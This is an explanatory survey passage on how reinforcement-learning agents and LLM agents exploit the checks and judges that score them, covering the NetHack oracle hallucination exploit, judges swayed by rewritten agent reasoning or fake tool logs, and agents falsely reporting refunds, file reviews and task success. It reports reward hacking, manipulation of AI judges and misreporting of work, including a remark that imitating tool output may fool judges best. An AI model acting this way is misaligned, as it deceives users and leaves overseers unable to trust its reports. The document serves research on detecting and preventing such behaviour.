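Klissarov and colleagues call what happened in the oracle task "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards can each lead to acceptable behavior on their own but to misbehavior when added together. The message reward gave the agent no reason to look for a false Oracle, but through it the agent learned to survive long enough to find and defeat a yellow mold. The hallucination then earned the agent the task reward. The team multiplied the task reward by 10 and the message reward by 0.1, so one apparent Oracle was worth 500, while the first appearance of a message with a score of 1 was worth 0.1.

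The term overstates the role of the combination. The agent trained on the task reward alone behaved acceptably only because it never got far enough to earn any reward. The flaw in the check existed before anyone added the message reward, and any other source of survival skills might have exposed it. Dharna and colleagues similarly warn that more capable search methods may find exploits that weaker ones missed.

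Agents trained with the largest version of Llama 2 as the judge, at 70 billion parameters, completed the oracle task much more consistently than those trained with the 13 and 7 billion parameter versions, which fits this reading. If most of these successes came from hallucination, as seems likely, a better judge of messages made the exploit more common.

### A reworded prompt and a repaired check

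The team also reworded Llama 2's instructions while leaving the flawed check in place. In the new version, they called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked about the messages' obvious effects, and told Llama 2 to comment on its uncertainty. The two versions would mean nearly the same thing to a human reader, but with the new one, the agent learned to go down through the dungeon and look for the real Oracle.

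The rewording made no significant difference when the goal was to maximize the score, which an agent can do in many ways. In the oracle task, it apparently shifted Llama 2's preferences enough for the agent to learn a different solution. The paper doesn't identify which preferences mattered. Since the team tried only one rewording, the result shows that the behavior was sensitive to the prompt, but not how to write a safe one.

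Repairing the check is more dependable. In a variant called "oracle-sober", success counts only if the agent isn't hallucinating, so the exploit no longer works. The agent with both rewards still solved this version, though less often. The message reward could therefore support the intended solution as well as the exploit.

### Later rewards from captions and images

Researchers have since changed most parts of Motif. In *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) wanted a separate reward for each of several skills, such as going downstairs or trading with shopkeepers. They found that the messages alone gave the LLM too little context for this, so they also showed it the character's dungeon level and experience level, and what had changed over the previous 100 steps.

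They also replaced the oracle task with reaching the level where the Oracle lives, because a player must get there to win the game but doesn't need to meet the Oracle. Hallucinating a character doesn't help an agent reach that level. Their agent reached it in 29% of games, compared with 2% for an agent trained by Motif's method. The 2% isn't comparable with the earlier 30% because the newer Motif agent received no task reward.

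Motif also needs a collection of recorded games before training can start. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) removed this requirement by having an LLM label messages while the agent plays. Labeling each message as helpful or unhelpful worked about as well as comparing pairs of messages.

A crude reward based on the similarity between the words in a message and the words in the goal did nearly as well on the standard tasks. But when the team tried two opposite goals, collecting gold without killing monsters and killing monsters without collecting gold, the crude reward produced almost identical agents, presumably because the two goals consist of nearly the same words. Agents trained with the LLM's labels behaved differently from each other. Zheng and colleagues kept the original oracle task in their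 tests but noted that agents can exploit it, so a high success rate there doesn't show that an agent found the real Oracle.

An LLM that judges messages must also be able to tell what counts as progress. In *NetHack*, Llama 2 could infer this from its knowledge of the game. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) applied Motif's method in a setting where the LLM had no information about the agent's mission. The resulting reward model predicted the LLM's preferences correctly in 50.2% of new cases, about the rate expected by chance, so the agent learned nothing from its rewards.

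Other researchers use no captions and have a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, judge the agent's behavior. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested rewards based on how closely that behavior matched a written instruction. Across three games, agents with two such rewards scored 41% and 49% lower than an agent that received only a bonus for exploring. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the goal was to grab a key and leave the room, agents earned rewards even for falling off cliffs. The models also gave high scores to behavior that violated the instruction, for example after the researchers had inserted "do not" into it.

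Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, saw the same problem with a simulated robot arm. They trained it on an assembly task, with rewards based only on a vision-language model's judgments of whether the task was complete. The rewards rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model often reported success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the part. The errors came from a learned judge here, rather than from a programmed check as in the oracle task.

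Both teams reduced the damage by making the judge stricter. Huang and colleagues rewarded each instruction only once, required a close match, and lowered the reward for any instruction that the model marked as fulfilled too often. This raised average performance by 67% for one type of reward and 22% for the other. Gumbsch and colleagues used a few expert demonstrations to refine the judge's instructions before training, mainly to reduce false positives.

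In all of these cases, the agent could influence what the judge saw only by acting. Dharna and colleagues also describe a case in which the system being judged wrote the description. ACES, a program that generates programming puzzles, used one LLM to write puzzles and another to label the skills each puzzle required. It was designed to collect puzzles for as many combinations of skills as possible. In a test that started from only three puzzles, the first LLM began adding comments to simple code that claimed the code required skills such as tree traversal. The second LLM copied these claims into its labels, so the collection looked far more varied than it was. The developers solved the problem by hiding the comments from the second LLM.

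## Web agents judged with their own reasoning in view

At each step, a web agent reads a page in a browser, writes a few sentences of reasoning, and clicks or types something. A judge that reads this reasoning gets the agent's own account of every step, much as the labeling model in ACES got the puzzle writer's comments.

Some judges have accepted an agent's false account of its actions even though nobody was trying to fool them. For AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues compared twelve LLM judges with six experts who labeled 1,302 runs. They then studied the mistakes of a judge that used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In one run, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge agreed. In another run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and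 then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated this claim in its explanation and passed the run.

None of the twelve judges reached 70% precision, which is the share of the runs a judge passed that were really successes. Even the best judge was wrong about three in ten of the runs it passed. Errors like these can reverse a comparison between agents. On one set of tasks, the experts found that an agent based on GPT-4o succeeded 42.3% of the time and one based on the open model Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%. The GPT-4o judge scored them at 50.0% and 52.6%, which put Qwen2.5-VL ahead.

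The experts' labels are also open to dispute. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) rechecked 30 runs that the experts had labeled successes and considered eight of them failures.

In the two examples, the agents' words probably misled the judge, but the judge might have missed the wrong product or the unapplied filter even without them. To find out, researchers have to change only the words and keep everything else the same.

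### Changing only the words

*Gaming the Judge* does this with finished runs. A run of K steps consists of observations o (here screenshots), pieces of reasoning c and actions a:

T = (o₁, c₁, a₁), (o₂, c₂, a₂), …, (o_K, c_K, a_K)

Another LLM, Claude Sonnet 4, rewrites each piece of reasoning, using only what the agent had seen and done up to that step. The screenshots and actions stay unchanged. A judge then grades both versions, and a reliable judge should give both the same verdict.

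In the paper's main example, a user wants a hot spring package in Beppu, Japan, from March 30 to April 2, 2025, with breakfast and dinner. The agent clicks March 31 as the check-in date, filters for both meals, and chooses a twin room for ¥15,325 a night. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the judge, fails the run because the check-in date is wrong.

At that click, the agent originally reasoned that it needed to select March 30. In the rewritten version, the agent states that it has selected March 30 and that the system has confirmed the date. Given this version, the same judge passes the run and explains that the agent applied the required filters.

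The original reasoning didn't match the click either, but it only stated an intention, and the judge detected the mismatch. The rewritten reasoning reports a result, which the judge apparently accepted without checking it against the click. The judge had access to the click on March 31 both times, so the fault lies with the judge rather than the information it was given.

### A plain agent and a confident one

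Before the main experiment, the team set up a test closer to ordinary use. They ran two web agents, both based on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, on 50 booking, shopping and navigation tasks. They told one agent to describe any problems plainly and the other to sound confident and treat problems as minor.

The two agents succeeded almost equally often, but the judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate. GLM-4.1V overestimated it by 19.6 points and GPT-4o by 22.9 points, or about ten or eleven extra successes on 50 tasks.

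Both numbers are for the confident agent, and one is its true success rate. Confidence may not explain all of the gap between them, because GPT-4o also marks many failed runs as successful when the reasoning is plain, as in the main experiment. Telling an agent how to reason can also change what it does next, so the team then rewrote finished runs.

### Nine judges and 800 runs

The main experiment used 800 runs on 659 tasks. The team took 300 runs from AgentRewardBench and collected the other 500. The nine judges ranged from small open models to GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and all could read text and images.

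With the original reasoning, the judges had similar F1 scores, a measure that combines precision and recall, ranging from 0.81 to 0.88. Their false positive rates varied much more, from 6.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 41.9% for Pixtral 12B. F1 was also a poor predictor of which judges the rewriting would fool.

The team rewrote the reasoning in five ways. Two change only the tone, making the agent sound either confident or slow and careful. The other three change the content:

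- Inventing progress, for example by claiming that a shop already lists the right shoes when the agent is only typing its search.
- Blaming the website for problems that never occurred.
- Redefining the task so that what the agent did seems to fulfill it.

Changes of tone raised false positives by about 5 to 10 points, and the careful tone had the smaller effect. Invented progress raised them by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. The careful tone also serves as a rough control, since the same LLM rewrote the text at similar or greater length. The verdicts changed relatively little, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the large effect of invented progress.

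Still, tone alone was sometimes enough to change the verdict. One user asked for the highest price paid for a high-rise apartment in San Francisco's Mission Bay in 2021. The agent found a sale for $1.08 billion, recognized that the building was an office complex, and ended by asking whether it should keep looking. Claude Sonnet 4 judged this run a success once the reasoning sounded confident and analytical, although the agent had never found the price of an apartment.

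Redefining a task can lead a judge to count giving up as success. An agent looking for cruises through the Suez Canal clicked around a single operator's website, found none and stopped. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge, first criticized it for visiting irrelevant pages. After the rewriting, it praised the search as thorough and accepted "no cruises" as a valid answer.

### What "up to 90%" means

The paper's abstract reports that manipulated reasoning can inflate false positive rates "by up to 90%". This is a relative increase and doesn't mean that a judge passed 90% of failed runs. GPT-4o passed 29.2% of the failed runs with the original reasoning. Adding invented progress to the reasoning raised that rate by 27.3 points to about 56%, a relative increase of 93.8%. The published rates fit a total of 360 failed runs, which would mean GPT-4o went from passing about 105 of them to about 203.

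Relative increases can also make a good judge look worse than a poor one. Blaming the website raised o4-mini's false positive rate by only 7.5 percentage points, but this was a 117% increase because the rate started so low. o4-mini still rejected about 86% of the failed runs.

The judges may rely on the agent's text because they are bad at reading screenshots. To test this, the team replaced the screenshots with written captions. Invented progress in the agent's text then raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 17.5 points, compared with 27.3 points with screenshots. Difficulty reading screenshots may therefore explain part of the effect, but most of it remained.

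The labels treated as correct for the 500 new runs came from GPT-5. The team checked GPT-5 against one person's labels on 50 tasks, and the two agreed every time. But the other models' scores on this sample imply that only two or four of the 50 runs fell into the category being scored, so the perfect agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Occasional wrong labels would shift the false positive rates somewhat, but they couldn't explain why a judge changes its verdict when only the wording changes.

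### Warnings, checklists and more computing

The cheapest remedy is to warn the judge. The team told the judges to base their decisions on the actions and screenshots, and not to trust the agent's reasoning blindly. This helped every judge in the table, but Pixtral 12B only slightly:

| Judge | False positive rate, original reasoning | Points added by invented progress | Points added despite the warning |
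|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6.4% | 7.5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.6% | 7.5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 27 | 18 |
| Pixtral 12B | 41.9% | 36 | 32 |

Another remedy is to give the judge a checklist. The team took this from WebJudge, a method for web agents that Xue, Qi and colleagues developed in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025). WebJudge first lists the key requirements of the task. It then rates each screenshot for relevance and keeps the highest-rated ones. Finally, it uses those screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the agent met the requirements. With o4-mini as the underlying model, its verdicts matched human verdicts 85.7% of the time.

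In *Gaming the Judge*, the checklist reduced the effect of invented progress for some judges, but less consistently than the warning did. Xue and colleagues designed WebJudge to leave out the agent's reasoning and final reply, partly because final replies often contained invented claims. The experiment must have used a version that included the reasoning, since changing only the reasoning changed the verdicts.

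The team also gave the judges more computing time, either by taking the majority of up to 32 independent verdicts on the same run or by letting the judge reason longer before deciding. Invented progress raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by about 93% with 4 verdicts per run and by about 84% with 32. These must be relative increases, because a rate of 29% can't rise by 93 points. Eight times as much computing therefore helped only a little. A majority vote removes random errors, but it can't help much if the judge believes the same false claim most of the time.

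Longer reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4 more. Raising its reasoning limit from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (pieces of words) cut the increase from about 36% to 22%. For the confident tone, the benefit shrank at the largest limits.

### The price of hiding the reasoning

An agent's reasoning can't mislead a judge that never sees it, but *Gaming the Judge* found that removing the original, unmanipulated reasoning made many judges worse at recognizing real successes. The largest drop was for o4-mini, whose recall fell about 13 points from 80%.

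This is probably because a list of actions is hard to interpret by itself. In the search for shoes, the log records that the agent typed something into element 1604, and the agent explains in its reasoning that this is the site's search box. Without such explanations, a judge has to work out the purpose of each click from the screenshots.

Whether hiding the agent's reasoning is worth the lost recall depends on the judge and on how often agents write misleading reasoning. For o4-mini, invented progress added 7.5 points to the false positive rate, so losing 13 points of recall on honest successes seems worthwhile only if false claims are very common. For GPT-4o, the same manipulation added 27 points, and hiding the reasoning would prevent that entire increase.

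Judges are still too lenient when the agent's reasoning is hidden. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) tested judges on about 1,300 runs, leaving out text written by the agents. The judges caught between 34% and 78% of the failures, depending on the model, and often invented their own justifications for flawed runs. An agent's false claims therefore add to a leniency that many judges already have.

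### Stricter or more discerning?

*Gaming the Judge* found that the remedies tended to lower recall as well as false positives. Manipulation overturned up to 30% to 40% fewer correct rejections when the reasoning was hidden or the judge was given a strong warning, but recall fell by 10 to 20 points. The paper concludes that these remedies mostly make the judge stricter, without making it much better at telling real progress from fake.

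Suppose a judge scores runs from 0 to 10 and passes those with at least 5. Three failed runs score 1, 3 and 4, and three successful ones score 5, 6 and 9, so every verdict is right. If someone adds false claims to the failed runs and each gains 2 points, they score 3, 5 and 6, and two of them pass. Raising the passing score to 7 would reject all three failed runs, but also two of the three successful ones. A more discerning judge would check the claims against the screenshots and not award the extra 2 points.

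The evidence for the researchers' conclusion is suggestive but incomplete. A judge's recall can fall because it has become stricter or because it has lost useful information. Hiding the reasoning seems to have partly had the second effect, because precision hardly improved when recall fell. To separate the two explanations, the team could have collected scores instead of verdicts and compared the judges' AUROC, which doesn't depend on the decision threshold.

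Andrade and colleagues made judges more discerning by splitting their work into two steps. The judge first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a good run would look like. It is then shown what the agent did. With GPT-5 as the judge, the share of failures caught rose from 78% to 87%, while recall of successes slipped from 86% to 85%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of failures caught rose more, from 55% to 76%, but recall of successes dropped from 94% to 88%.

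Some of that lost recall may come from justified rejections. If a user asks for the cheapest product and the agent buys the first search result, the benchmark's program may count the run as a success because that product happened to be the cheapest. A judge that has reasoned about the task beforehand may reject the run because the agent never compared prices.

Rosset and colleagues distinguish more clearly between a judge's strictness and its ability to tell successful runs from failed ones. They compared several judges with human labels on 106 runs by a web agent. One judge was their own Universal Verifier, which writes its criteria before it sees the run and picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It scores the run once from the record of actions and again with the screenshots, and it relies on the screenshots where they conflict with the agent's claims.

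| Judge | Underlying model | Failed runs passed | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% |

With a newer model, WebJudge became stricter and rejected more than twice as many real successes as before. The Universal Verifier rejected about as many successes as WebJudge did with that model, but it passed far fewer failures, so its advantage comes from separating successes from failures more accurately. It still rejected almost a third of the successes, which would make an agent look considerably worse than it is.

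These results show that designers can change more than a judge's strictness. But neither project rewrote the agents' reasoning, so the results don't show how well the improved judges resist made-up claims of progress.

### What the rewriting leaves open

In the main experiment, the researchers instructed an LLM to write the misleading reasoning. No agent learned to write it, and the researchers didn't use the verdicts to train anything.

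That makes it hard to estimate the size of the effect for ordinary agents. Real reasoning rarely contains invented progress at every step, so the damage may be smaller. But the team tried only five styles from a single rewriting model. An agent that learned from thousands of verdicts might find wording that misleads the judge more often, including odd phrases no person would think of.

All nine judges date from 2024 or 2025, and the stronger ones were already harder to fool. The closest test of newer judges uses video instead of websites. In *Don't Read the Log*, Xu (2026) studied agents that plan and generate short video clips, with a judge that decides whether the clip shows what the user asked for. The design is much like that of *Gaming the Judge*, with the video frames held fixed and only the accompanying text changed.

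Each clip was meant to show two events, such as a woman picking up a mug and then drinking from it. In 59 of the 109 clips, the second event was missing. Xu added a log that reported a successful tool call and an automated check that had found both events. The table gives the share of the faulty clips that each judge accepted:

| Judge | No text | Log claims success | Log claims success, judge told to use only the frames |
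|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 17% | 78% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 19% | 90% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 7% | 83% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12% | 14% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 9% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The three open Qwen models failed badly, while the log barely affected the three commercial models. The last two rows come from small samples. Claude Opus 5 judged only ten faulty clips and accepted one each time. Still, the results suggest that newer commercial judges may be much less vulnerable than the ones in *Gaming the Judge*, at least to this kind of text.

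Size alone didn't protect the open models. The largest was fairly resistant to false narration and subtitles, but it accepted the false log. Xu suspects that such models have learned to treat tool records as authoritative, which would be reasonable if a tool had checked the clip. A misleading agent might therefore do better by imitating a tool's output than by praising its own work.

The log had its largest effect on near misses. Xu explains this with a simple model in which the judge accepts a clip with probability σ(ℓ + w). Here ℓ measures how strongly the frames speak for success, w is the push from the text, and σ turns the sum into a probability:

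σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose the text adds w = 3 to the log-odds of acceptance. If the frames alone give a clip an 18% chance of acceptance (ℓ = −1.5), the text raises it to 82%. If the frames make success look almost impossible and give it a 0.25% chance (ℓ = −6), the same text raises it only to about 5%. In a separate test with real videos of an entirely different action, a false log hardly increased wrong acceptances. A booking that is right except for a check-in date one day off is more like the near misses than like those videos.

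### Choosing what the judge may read

Xu's remedy is to show the judge only the kind of evidence that could settle each requirement. The judge sees only the frames when it checks whether the woman drank, and only the log when it checks whether the agent wrote a plan first. With this rule, the 8B judge accepted 14% of the faulty clips in a simulated production loop, compared with 72% when it saw everything. Its accuracy on questions about the process stayed between 89% and 100%.

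Judging a video clip by its frames alone avoids most of the drawbacks of hiding a web agent's reasoning, because the frames show whether someone drinks. Screenshots of a website often lack the information a judge needs. For example, an edit can look finished on the screen although the agent never saved it. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two kinds of check on 120 computer tasks. An LLM judge that used the agent's reasoning and actions to choose which screenshots to examine agreed with people on 95 tasks, while a program that inspected the end state agreed on 113.

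Where nobody has written such a program, the judge can look for evidence itself. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a judge that opens files, queries databases and takes new screenshots after the agent has finished. The judge can use the agent's closing message to decide where to look, but never accepts it alone as proof of success. If the evidence is inconclusive, the judge abstains.

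On Android phone tasks, this judge passed 7.7% of the failed runs, compared with 15.4% for an ordinary judge using the same model, and recognized more of the successes (87.9% against 69.7%). On desktop tasks, it passed 13.9% of the failed runs instead of 27.9%, but recognized slightly fewer of the successes (71.3% against 75.0%). It abstained on about a fifth of the runs, which these figures count as rejections. Sun and colleagues could inspect the phone or computer afterwards, but a judge of a hotel booking usually has no access to the hotel's database.

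## Agents that report success when the task has failed

The misleading reasoning in *Gaming the Judge* came from the researchers. But agents also report successes that never happened without anyone prompting them to. An airline's customer-service agent may tell a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, although the database has no record of it. Such a run is a false success: the agent says the task is done, and the end state shows that it is not. (Some agents do the reverse and reach the right end state by breaking the rules.)

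Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted false successes in two large collections of runs and tested whether LLM judges could find them.

### How often it happens

The first collection comes from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. The collection contains 9,876 runs from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. After each run, a program checks whether the final database matches the one the task calls for. The databases did not match in 1,730 runs.

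To sort these failures, Advani searched each agent's closing message for typical phrases. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" counted as a claim of success, and those such as "I cannot" as an admission of failure. A message with both kinds of phrase or neither counted as ambiguous.

| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Admitted failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
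| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The 616 false successes make up 36% of the failures and about 6% of all runs. The share of failures that were reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking produces long reasoning before it answers, but this reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

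A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them. Still, the method detects a kind of wording and doesn't verify individual claims. If a customer wants to cancel two bookings and the agent cancels only one, the agent's statement "Your booking has been cancelled" is true, but the run can count as a false success. The count also includes honest mistakes, such as booking the wrong flight in the belief that it's the right one.

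The second collection comes from AppWorld, where agents operate email, payment, music and shopping apps through code. It avoids the problem of wording because an agent that finishes records either "success" or "fail" in a database. A program then checks the apps independently. Two of the four agent designs recorded "success" every time they finished, whatever the outcome, so Advani left them out. The other two produced 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, and the agent had recorded "success" in 75.8% of them. The share ranged from 67% for Llama 3 to 89% for DeepSeek Coder.

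A user would probably care more about how often a recorded success is false. By the paper's counts, these two designs recorded "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those entries (71%) were false. The agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, so current agents may well do better.

Telecom differs from the other two domains in the first collection because its customers can check whether the problem is gone, while in the others only the agent can change the environment. Advani suggests that a second party who can check may suppress false claims, but calls this a hypothesis because it rests on one domain with 15 false successes. Telecom differs in other ways too. Customers can do part of the work themselves, so the agent has less to report as finished. The search patterns also include words for refunds, orders and reservations but none for phone repairs. A better test would give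 agents the same tasks with and without a customer who can check the result.

### What the judges could tell

Advani gave about 300 of the customer-service runs to five LLM judges, which had to decide whether the agent had completed the task and how confident they were. The table shows the AUROC for separating false successes from real ones:

| Judge | Whole run | Without closing message | Without any of the agent's prose | Whole run plus task specification |
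|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | – |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | – |

Giving the judges a checklist and an instruction to go through the run turn by turn didn't help much either. No judge exceeded 0.65 in any setup, and several did no better than chance.

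The task specification lists the actions the agent should have taken, yet it helped the judges surprisingly little. With the same view of the run, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.576 to 0.632. Advani instead compares the 0.632 with a score of 0.640 without the specification, and concludes that the judges have enough information but fail to use it. However, the 0.640 comes from a setup that also left out the closing message, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the specification. The judges may also have missed important details. The paper describes a text format for the runs that cuts every tool result to 300 characters, and it doesn't make clear whether the judges read these shortened records.

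A second comparison tested how well the judges' scores separated false successes from admitted failures. All of these runs failed, so a perfect judge would reject them with equal confidence and get an AUROC of about 0.5. The judges got between 0.18 and 0.30, which means that in about 70% to 82% of pairs with one run of each kind, they rated the false success as more complete. The designer has no reason to prefer the false success, so its U is at best equal to that of the admitted failure, but its J is usually higher. If such a judge supplied the reward, an agent that had failed would usually get more reward by hiding the failure.

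### Are confident closing messages to blame?

Advani's explanation is that judges take a confident closing message as proof of completion. The most direct evidence is a small experiment in the paper's appendix, in which GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of admitted failures to claim success and left the rest of each run unchanged. On 45 runs that had contained an explicit admission, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed 11 verdicts (24%). Confident wording can mislead these judges, as it did in *Gaming the Judge*, but about three quarters of their verdicts stayed the same.

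Trusting the agent's closing message can't be the main reason the judges failed to separate false successes from real ones. Removing that message raised the AUROC by only 0.03 on average, and removing all of the agent's prose raised it by less than 0.02. Judges that never saw a false claim could still barely detect the failure. Real successes also usually end with a confident message, so trusting such messages makes the two groups look alike. To tell them apart, a judge has to work out from the actions whether the database ended up in the right state, and these judges mostly couldn't.

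Even the tendency to rate false successes above admitted failures doesn't depend only on the closing message. The values are between 0.18 and 0.30 in all 25 combinations of judge and setup, including those without the agent's prose, so something in the actions must also make admitted failures look worse. Perhaps the actions in admitted failures include more visible errors, or a command that transfers the customer to a human.

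AppWorld seems to offer a cleaner test, because its agents write no closing message and the judges saw only the names of the commands. The best judge reached an AUROC of 0.54. This test again compared false successes with admitted failures and asked the judges whether the agent had completed the task. The right answer was "no" for all 200 runs, so a score near 0.5 isn't a bad result, although Advani counts it as another failure and suggests that the judges mistook a long list of commands for progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores, between 0.27 and 0.37, are more informative. They mean that it tended to rate the false successes as more complete than the admitted failures, even without a confident closing message to trust.

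### Counting words

Advani got better results with a much simpler method, training classifiers that count words and pairs of words in a run, give more weight to the rarer ones, and learn from labeled examples which ones are associated with false success. On customer-service tasks outside the training data, one classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83. If people reviewed the 10% of runs it ranked as most suspicious, they would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best LLM judge. Half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. The classifier takes about a thousandth of a second per run, while an LLM judge takes about four seconds.

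The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, which got no labeled examples. It may also be circular, because the labels come from the wording of the closing message, which the classifier reads. To check for this, Advani trained a classifier on everything except the closing message, and it still reached 0.92. This reduces the concern, but the same tasks could apparently appear in both training and testing, so the classifier may have learned to recognize tasks on which agents often fail.

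The classifiers depend heavily on the vocabulary of the domain they were trained on. When they were trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, their AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. With 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest classifier's AUROC recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83. The classifiers are also easy to evade. When GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 admitted failures to claim success, the classifier flagged only 10.

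On AppWorld, a classifier that read the sequence of commands scored 0.95 at separating false successes from admitted failures. Both groups contain only failed runs, so the classifier is useful only when somebody already knows that a run has failed.

### Newer judges and real reports

The five judges date from 2024 and 2025. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, used a newer judge, GPT-6 Astra, on reports that coding agents had written for real developers. By the team's own reading, 37% of 435 reports contained at least one claim that the record of the work contradicted or didn't support. The team also studied separate cases in which an agent admitted a false or unsupported claim after a user objected. Some of those claims accompanied real achievements. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done"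 after uploading the result to the wrong repository.

The team gave GPT-6 Astra 419 of the 435 reports, each with the preceding record, and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the team told the same model to compare each claim with the record and look for known types of misreporting, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

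These figures make it doubtful that LLM judges are generally unsuited to the task, but they don't show directly that a newer judge would do well on Advani's runs. Yang and colleagues excluded claims that couldn't be settled from the record, and comparing a sentence with a log is easier than inferring the state of a database.

The 37% also includes small errors, such as when an agent reported "infinite scroll" for a list that loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* applied a much stricter standard to the same public collection of coding sessions and found severe overselling in 1.8% of them.

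### Reviews of files that nobody opened

A customer-service agent may not know that its refund failed, but an agent should find it easier to tell whether it has opened a file. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built a test around this called OverclaimBench. Agents review a collection of files, write a one-page brief, and state how they scoped the review. The five tasks are auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing a company's cloud infrastructure, deciding whether a payments service is ready for release, vetting 240 mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's work from 519 documents.

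The team tested eight commercial models (including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Grok 4.6) and four open ones in 1,140 runs. Each commercial model ran in its developer's own coding tool. The instructions put no pressure on the agents to hide anything, and every collection was small enough for the commercial models to read in full.

A program counted a file as opened if the agent's tools returned at least one line that occurs in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one required file unopened in 67.9% of runs. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each agent's report with the list of opened files. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unopened files. The team calls both kinds of report misleading.

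| Model | Incomplete runs | Of these, false claim of a complete review | Of these, gap not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 74% | 9% |

Across all twelve models, the share of misleading reports among incomplete runs ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

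Explicit false claims are stronger evidence than omissions. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In another, Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of 221 code files and wrote that it had read every one, "not a sample". A report that doesn't mention the unopened files is harder to assess, because searching a large codebase can be a reasonable way to review it. GPT-5.6-terra accurately reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had not opened 85 of them, and many readers would assume that it had.

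When the LLM judge graded each incomplete run eight times, all eight verdicts agreed for 91% of the runs. This consistency doesn't show whether people would have agreed with the judge, although it had an easier job than most judges because it received the list of unopened files.

To see whether the gaps mattered, the team planted one to four defects in each collection, such as a fraud alarm whose automatic response was switched off. They first confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported each defect, and did not report it after they had repaired it. Agents that opened every file missed 32% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%. Unread text explains most of the misses. Agents reported 83% of defects when they had received every line needed to recognize them, and only 2% otherwise.

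Agents that admitted gaps in their work missed even more of the defects, 77%, partly because many of the admissions came from the review of proofs, where defects were especially hard to find. Readers therefore can't take an honest report as a sign of thorough work, but they can learn from it that a defect may remain.

In a separate experiment with 1,200 runs, the team either required or prohibited subagents, which are helper agents that take on part of the work. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 out of 600 without subagents to 195 out of 600 with them. The share of these that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%, but the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183.

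Smyth and colleagues designed the collections to demand a thorough review, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, so the 67.9% isn't an estimate for everyday work. They also refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have affected how the models compare.

### Strategy, habit or error

An agent may falsely report success by mistake, because it didn't notice that something had gone wrong. It may do so out of habit, writing its usual confident summary despite having evidence of the failure. Or it may do so strategically, hiding the failure to gain something, such as a better grade. A designer needs to know which of these happened, because clearer error messages can help an agent notice failures but won't stop it from hiding them on purpose.

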